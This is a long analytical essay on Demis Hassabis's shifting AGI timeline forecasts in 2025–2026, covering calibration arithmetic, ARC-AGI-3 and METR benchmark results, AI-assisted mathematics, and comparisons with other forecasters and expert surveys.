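| 2025, Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | Median at the end of 2029 or 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| June 2025 | 50% within five to ten years | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 | Wilkins |
| July 2025 | 50% by 2030 | Median in or around 2030 | *Timeline for AGI* |
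| About December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 | TeamDay |
| January 2026, Davos | "Still on the same kind of timeline" | As in Paris | World Economic Forum |
| Earlier in 2026 | Three to five years | About 2029 to 2031 | Kanchwala |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | Versolexis |
| 22 May 2026, Stanford | "Maybe" 2030, plus or minus a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | McDowell |
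| Published 26 May 2026 | Still around 2030, with 2029 a possibility | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| July 2026, essay | "Probably only a few short years away" | Roughly 2028 to 2031 | Hassabis |
| 2026, with Wendy Hall | Four or five years; 50% by 2030 | Median at about the end of 2030 | The AI Corner |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

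He has also given the date more loosely. In an interview for the startup accelerator Y Combinator, he told founders that his timeline was "like 2030 or something like this", according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future*. He meant that anyone starting a company on a deep technical problem now has to allow for AGI appearing along the way.

Hassabis's forecast moved less between May and July 2026 than the headlines implied. A margin of a year around 2030 already includes at least half of 2029, so the mention of 2029 in Axios is not necessarily an earlier forecast than the one at Stanford. The Axios interview may also have taken place before the Stanford talk, since Axios says only that it spoke to him after his appearance at I/O. Unlike the Stanford talk, the July essay includes a word for probability ("probably") but no year.

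The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, from 2026, gives a wider range. It summarises an interview with the news site Semafor, probably the one he gave on the day of his I/O keynote. Counted from that day, the range runs from May 2028 to May 2031. If the headline is accurate, he gave a three-year range and a two-year range within one week, which is another reason not to treat the margin at Stanford as a precise interval.

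### A shorter wait or an earlier date

A forecast can seem to get more urgent even when the predicted date hasn't changed. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI is four years away, and in 2027 that it is three years away, has named 2030 both times. Most accounts of Hassabis's forecasts compare the number of years without adjusting for when he made each forecast.

澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a steady tightening, from "within five years" in April to "three to five years" at Stanford and "two to three years" in October. The first step does not change the date, because April 2031 is inside the Stanford range. The report also misquotes the Stanford talk as forecasting three to five years with an error of at most one year. The three-to-five-year range already includes that margin, since mid-2029 to mid-2031 was about three to five years away when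 he spoke. Adding another year at each end would make the range two to six years.

Between Stanford and October, by contrast, Hassabis's expected date moved about 14 months earlier. On 22 May, the middle of 2030 was 4.1 years away. Five months later it was 3.7 years away, so he could have said "about three to five years" again without changing his mind. Instead, he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years. The midpoint of that range is two and a half years from October 2026, or about spring 2029. The wait had shortened by 1.6 years, but only 0.4 years had passed, so the other 1.2 years came from a change in his forecast.

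His own words support this. When Stebbings asked him in April whether AGI was closer than he had thought and whether his view had changed over time, he answered, "Not really." In October he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The October range also ends in the autumn of 2029, before the year he had long named.

Kanchwala cautions that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures, with some reporting that he gave longer windows at Davos and at the AI summit in India in February. This makes it hard to trace a steady shift in his forecast through 2026. The disagreement casts little doubt on the latest change, since the Stanford figure is on record and Hassabis himself said his date was moving.

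### Was the change a sound update?

On the two bell curves, Hassabis's Stanford forecast implied a 6% or a 21% chance that AGI would arrive by spring 2029. His October forecast implied a 50% chance, if the midpoint of "two to three years" was his median. New evidence can justify a change this large, and forecasters should update when it does. But how often should a well-calibrated forecaster expect to move so far?

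Probability theory limits how likely a forecaster should think such a shift is. Their probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, because if they expected it to rise on average, they should raise it now. A probability that starts at 6% can reach 50% at most about one time in eight, since one-eighth of 50% is about 6%, and only if it drops to zero in all other cases. So if Hassabis was 80% sure of his margin in May, he should have thought there was at most a 12% chance of ever becoming as optimistic about spring 2029 as he was by October. The limit is 42% if he was 50% sure, and 18% on the lopsided curve.

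Something unlikely may have happened between the two forecasts, while Hassabis was watching AI progress from inside a frontier lab and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But the change in his forecast would be much less surprising if his margin at Stanford was too narrow, or if he never meant it to cover as much as 80% of the probability.

The October range is also hard to take literally, because it is only a year wide. If he was 50% sure of it and the distribution is again a bell curve, he now thinks there is only a 5% chance that AGI will come after mid-2030. If he was 80% sure, the chance is about 0.1%. Five months earlier, mid-2030 was his central guess. Very few people change their minds that completely in five months. It seems more likely that he rounds to a range of years when a journalist asks and doesn't work out how much probability falls outside it.

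His earlier dates also varied. The midpoint he gave in December 2025 and the median he endorsed in January 2026 were at least two and a half years apart, about twice the change from May to October, yet he didn't think he had changed his mind. Some of the movement in October is therefore probably noise in how he talks about dates. The best reading is that he did bring the date forward, by about a year, and that his margins are rough impressions which anyone making plans should widen.

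"Updating nearer and nearer" would be a mistake if he meant that he expects to keep moving the date closer, because a forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it now. The phrase is fine as a description of the past few months, since several pieces of evidence in a row sometimes point the same way.

### What would count as failure

If AGI arrived in late 2028, most people would say Hassabis had been right about it coming soon, but the date would fall outside his Stanford range, as would 2032. The October forecast's range includes late 2028 but ends earlier, in October 2029.

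If AGI comes late, whether the forecast failed depends on the missing probability. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 is 3% on the narrower bell curve, 16% on the wider one and 28% on the lopsided one, so that outcome would be a clear failure only on the narrower curve. By the end of 2033 the chances fall to almost zero, 1% and 7%, and if AGI still hadn't arrived, the forecast would be hard to defend on any reading.

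People can judge the forecast only if they can tell whether AGI has arrived. Besides the Einstein test and new discoveries, Hassabis suggested to Fridman a "brute force test" of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, or having top experts probe the system, according to *Timeline for AGI*. But he hasn't set a pass mark or said who would choose the tasks, so two fair-minded judges could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether he was right.

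Blizine reports that Hassabis said in the interview with Allen that AGI would arrive through a series of gradual upgrades, not one abrupt disruption. This makes the date harder to check, because there may be no particular year in which AGI arrives. Experts can also be slow to judge a new theory, so they might conclude only in 2034 that a system built in 2030 was already AGI.

Showing that AGI has not arrived will be easier than showing that it has. Hassabis told the Y Combinator audience that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory were still unsolved, and that he thought AGI would need all of them. If the best systems still lack any one of these at the start of 2032, his Stanford forecast will have been wrong by his own standard, whatever else those systems can do and even if the companies selling them call them AGI.

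## Why he thinks AGI is close, and what he says is missing

At Stanford, Hassabis argued only briefly that AGI was close. He said that agents had become useful, other technologies were arriving early, and the leading labs could see what they still had to add. In McDowell's transcript, he stressed that "it's not any one thing", but he didn't say which technologies he meant or what was still missing.

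Outsiders can check Hassabis's claim about agents, but they have to trust him on the rest. People can also know exactly what is missing and still wait a long time for it, as mathematicians have waited 167 years for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Hassabis made a better argument when discussing Pong, the game in which DeepMind's first program could not win a point for months and then quickly became good. He said that throughout the history of AI, once researchers have had a foothold, they could usually climb from there. This is usually called hill climbing. Researchers make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat. They need a score that is quick to compute and responds to small improvements, which is why Pong looked hopeless until the first point. This raises the question of whether anyone has such a score for each capability Hassabis says is missing.

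He also told the students that the labs are too busy building their tools to find out everything the tools can do. People in the field call this a "capability overhang". If he is right, today's models already have some of the abilities they seem to lack, and better software around the models could bring them out.

### The one surprise in 15 years

Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, worked for language. A transformer learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. He was surprised that a system could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation.

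His explanation is that language is more grounded than linguists thought. A word is grounded if it is connected to the thing it stands for, as a child's word "hot" is connected to a burnt finger. He thinks some of this connection comes from the people who test the models. They rate a model's answers, and the company then uses reinforcement learning to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The testers live in the physical world, so their ratings give the model a little information about it, "in a very low bandwidth way".

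The bandwidth is indeed low. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Models trained without any ratings can already predict that a dropped glass will break. Most of the grounding must therefore come from the text, whose writers had seen and touched the things they described. Ratings probably do more to make a model use information it already has than to add new information about the world.

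The surprise is a reason to expect AGI sooner, because a step that Hassabis had thought necessary turned out not to be. But it also makes his forecast less certain, since he misjudged what language required and could also misjudge what the remaining capabilities require.

### Learning after training

At a Davos panel in January with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis said continual learning and world models might be essential if AI systems could not reach AGI by improving themselves, according to *The Cautious Optimist* (2026), a summary of the panel. He also doubted that current models could come up with new hypotheses and theories. In other interviews, he said AI systems also lack memory, long-term reasoning and consistency.

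Continual learning is hard because neural networks store what they learn in their weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a program measures the error in the model's output, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. When training ends, the company freezes the weights and serves the same copy to everyone. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation because it is part of the model's input. But the weights stay the same, so the next user may well see the same mistake.

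A company could keep training the model on its conversations, but it would run into what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on a new skill can damage old ones unless the training also covers those. A model that learns from its users can also pick up bad behaviour from them, and last month's safety test results might not hold for this month's version.

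The usual substitute is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, which can include notes the model has written for itself. This works well for anything that fits into words, such as an address or the rules of a game, but less well for know-how. Someone who forgot every operation could not become a surgeon by reading notes, even excellent ones. The window's size is also limited, and when it fills up, the software has to drop or summarise older material.

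### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence on how far notes can replace learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but not even a list of objects. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one action rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

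ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, and only a model that completes every level in no more actions than the baseline gets 100%. A program that eventually wins by trying everything therefore scores badly.

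The leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok-4.20. In June, people were still citing these scores against Hassabis's forecast. That objection was reasonable at the time, but it held only until September.

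ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why models were failing in the spring. The models could identify what individual actions did but could not combine those effects into an understanding of the game. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had observed both the rotation and the paint by its sixth move, but it never inferred that it should turn the bucket before dipping it, and it scored zero.

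Memory was part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, but it scored only 7.78% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company changed the software around the model so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories when they no longer fitted. In the game cd82, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Since the model itself had not changed, this is a clear case of the capability overhang that Hassabis described.

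The table gives scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The scores come from Particle.news, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard software keeps only the model's own notes, while the provider's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Provider's software |
|---|---|---|---|
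| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The current top score is 100%, or 81.2% on the standard software, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to master. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even after they began to win.

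Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" when the software preserved its reasoning, but only 62.7% at maximum effort when it didn't. Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, and the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

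None of this required changing the models' weights. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the public games, which developers can study in advance. Their models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what had happened so far, and used it to plan. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learned a game only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It used a freely available model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% in nine hours.

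So good notes can replace learning for a few hours, in a game with fixed rules that someone could write down. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can replace what an employee learns in a year. Continual learning remains a gap, but researchers should be able to measure it fairly easily by giving a system the same job for six months and seeing whether it improves.

### The physical world

Without a world model to predict the effects of its actions, an agent has to learn them by trial and error, which is risky when a mistake can cause harm, such as a fall down the stairs.

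Astra built small world models in ARC-AGI-3. In its notes it invented a shorthand for the position of each object and the effect of each control. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at this kind of modelling only months earlier.

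But these games take place on 4,096 cells and follow exact rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The physical world is harder to predict. In a kitchen, much is out of sight and things slip, and nobody can write down exact rules for how a crumpled shirt will move. DeepMind trains models on video to address this problem. Genie 3, from August 2025, could generate a scene for a user to move around in, but could keep it consistent for only a few minutes.

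Hassabis said at Davos that AGI should include robotics, and that hardware would limit how fast such systems can improve. A program can play millions of games overnight, but a robot has to practice picking up real cups one at a time. Simulators help only as far as they are accurate. Of all the missing abilities that can be clearly measured, robotics will probably take the longest to achieve.

### Long tasks and consistency

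The nonprofit METR measures progress on long tasks. It hires skilled professionals, times them on self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents try the same jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b describes how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

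*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest measurements, which include much longer tasks than before. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023.

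If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. After about 12 more doublings, by the middle of 2030, agents could complete tasks that take a person nearly 80 years. That figure can't be taken literally, since no one could time people on such tasks. But if the trend lasts even half that long, weak planning ability will not be what delays AGI.

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. A working week is more than three times the 12 hours Huxiu reported for the same model in September, and METR had already warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

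In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take two minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked. Today's models are far beyond that range, and for longer tasks human time is a better guide to difficulty.

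Consistency is a bigger worry. In Huxiu's figures, Astra's horizon at 80% reliability was only 70 minutes. If both figures fit the formula above, b is about 0.6, and Astra's success rate would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The true figure might therefore be much better. Still, an agent with a 50% horizon of a week could fail often on small jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job only 82% of the time.

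The failures are also uneven. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models become good at what their training covered well, which doesn't always match what people find easy. Hassabis complains about this inconsistency when he says that a medal-winning model can still make mistakes in elementary maths.

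### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics gives the best evidence on whether AI can have original ideas, because everyone can agree on whether a proof works.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for any ε > 0 it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, which means that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) credits the disproof to the model and reports that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

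The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find it by brute force. It is less clear how much a person steered the model towards it.

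The human contribution is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

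These are part of a much larger trend. The LessWrong writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. AI can do more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

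People posed all of these questions, so by Hassabis's standard even 32 famous solutions count for little. But he separates asking from solving too sharply. Proving a hard theorem requires guessing which intermediate statements are true and worth proving, and each guess is a small hypothesis. If brute force would not have found the Jacobian counterexample, then either the model or the person using it had some idea of where to look. The results of 2026 are good evidence that models can form hypotheses to answer a question someone has given them, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which new questions matter.

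ARC Prize's organisers have reached a similar view. Faisal reports that they think AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027. It will test for what they call the invention gap by checking whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### Sciences that need experiments

In mathematics, a computer can check a thousand of a model's wrong guesses and reject them all within hours. Hassabis pointed out at Davos that natural science is different. A chemist may not know whether a predicted compound will work until someone makes it, and software cannot speed that up. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, fewer than 50 will fit between the Stanford talk and the middle of 2030.

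This slows down training as well as discovery. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade every attempt immediately. It is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Models might still do well at such work if what they learn from mathematics and programming carries over.

METR's November tests suggest it has not carried over well so far. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that OpenAI found the same weakness in its own data. Although neither task is laboratory science, designing an evaluation is fairly close to designing an experiment, since both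 require deciding what is worth finding out.

AlphaFold shows a way around some of this. A model can learn without waiting for new measurements when decades of experiments have left a large set of reliable ones. But biologists already knew that protein structure was the problem to solve, whereas the crucial experiment for a new theory in biology or physics is often one that nobody has thought of doing.

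### The case that the gaps are deep

A sceptic can accept every result above and still think AGI is far away. Labs improve what they can score, and outsiders also measure progress with scorable tasks, so both will see rapid progress even if other abilities don't improve. On this view, the measured gains are real but cover only part of intelligence. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

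Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the problem is the language model itself. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models instead. He often cites a calculation that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text that goes into a large language model. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, then plan by comparing those predictions. The predictions would be abstract, ignoring details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

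The calculation proves less than it seems to, because people who are blind from birth receive almost none of that visual data and are as intelligent as anyone else. The number of bytes therefore can't be what matters most. Models also learned far more from text than either man's approach would have predicted, which surprised Hassabis and is evidence against LeCun. But LeCun's point about planning is good, and Hassabis agrees with much of it, since he also considers world models important. They differ mainly on whether a language model can be part of the solution.

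Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data but fail on more distant ones, and that they need help from explicit rules and programs. Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, since Zeng and colleagues got their high scores by making models write down a game's rules as code. But the models wrote that code themselves, for games they had not seen before. A few months earlier, those games had looked like a clear example of what neural networks cannot do.

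That is the best reply to the sceptics in general. They correctly identified a gap but overestimated how long it would last, at least where researchers had a score to improve. The reply is weaker for judgment and for new scientific questions, where the only scores come from experts' opinions or from experiments that take years. Hassabis's own standard for AGI requires those abilities, so his date depends on much faster progress there, or on skills from mathematics and code carrying over better than METR has found so far.

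## How his forecast compares with others, and how much weight it deserves

Other people who follow AI closely have given dates from 2027 to the next century, but they are often forecasting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a date can refer to a new capability, to its effects on the physical world, or to the point after which people can no longer change course. Hassabis's date refers to a capability, so the fairest comparison is with forecasts of when AI will match or beat people at thinking.

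### Forecasts from inside the industry

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of Minimal AGI, his own version of AGI, arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news aggregator Digg. He had given even odds of AGI by 2028 for years, so his forecast has changed only a little. Minimal AGI requires much less than Hassabis's AGI, so both men could be right if getting from one to the other takes a year or two.

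Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI because he doesn't expect a single moment when someone builds something completely different. In January he said that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months, according to the AI-assisted transcripts in Kinas (2026), *Insights from the Frontier*. He thought this would speed up AI research, and found it hard to see the whole process taking more than a few years. His forecast about software engineers can be checked in January 2027.

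In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company can set one to motivate its staff without expecting to meet it.

The closest match to Hassabis's forecast comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. In September he said AI might outdo top human experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three to four years, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* That means 2029 or 2030, close to Hassabis's date. Schulman also said it might take longer, because each new model seems astonishing at first and dull after some use, and he thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect.

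### Independent forecasters

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, states its milestones and probabilities much more precisely than Hassabis does. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

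Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This surprised the group, because less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues therefore brought their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would probably satisfy Hassabis's definition of AGI. In January, Lifland's median for AI at that level was 2035.

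These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition Hassabis didn't attach to his. Several simple extrapolations support them, giving dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This agreement provides only limited support, because the methods all assume the recent fast trend will continue, and much of the data comes from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. He gives a one in three chance that within a year, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, had spent a year and a half arguing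 that poor learning abilities hold models back at work. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has long argued that full automation is much further off. His median date for it is 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Even so, he gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's late date doesn't depend on AI stalling, since he also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

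The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan mainly disputes how much the date matters. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he took seriously the possibility of AI improving itself but denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could agree with him and still expect Hassabis's AGI around 2030.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
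|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | – |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | 50% before 2029 (August) |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | – |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2028 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | At least 35% before 2028 | Median of 2035 (January) |
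| Hassabis | October 2026 | All the brain's cognitive capabilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 (May) |
| Schulman | September 2026 | Better than top experts at all cognitive work on a computer | 2029 or 2030 | – |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | – |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | – |

Hassabis's forecast is no longer among the earliest, though in May it was not among the latest either. All the forecasters in the table whose earlier forecasts are known have moved their dates in the same direction this year. They were reacting to much of the same news, so their shifts don't independently confirm one another.

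### How much depends on the question

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that forecasts depend on how the question is worded. It covered 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was instead about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

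An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If the researchers' answers were consistent, their date for automating every occupation would be no later than 2047, their date for every task. Instead, when the question asked about occupations, their date was 69 years later, in 2116. Both dates were earlier than in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

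The analysis also adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gave only three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and there is more than one reasonable way to do each step. The choice of curve probably matters most for distant dates like 2116.

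Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an AI Digest survey of 421 people, who came mainly from the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were asked the same question as the researchers, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and half expected such machines by 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date, though some of the difference may be due to progress in the year or so between the surveys.

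Hassabis's 2030 is also 17 years earlier than the researchers' 2047, but he was answering an easier question in some respects. The researchers' question covers "every task", which seems to include physical work, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. Hassabis requires a very high level of thinking but doesn't mention cost.

Erdil's two figures show the effect of definitions less clearly. Full automation is harder than beating experts, but a person could give both a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040 for the same event. Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, offers a clearer comparison because it has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass several tests on a computer, and a general AI, which must also be able to assemble a model car. In 2025 the typical forecasts for the two were several years apart.

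### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, but forecasters have one on smaller questions. Around the start of 2025, respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
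| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

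These forecasts were good for a fast-moving field, except that those for Cybench and revenue were much too low and the one for public concern was too high. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. So being right about next year's benchmarks is little help in deciding whom to believe about AGI, since two people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much they matter.

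Broader groups of forecasters have mostly been too cautious about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions). Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own and others' predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

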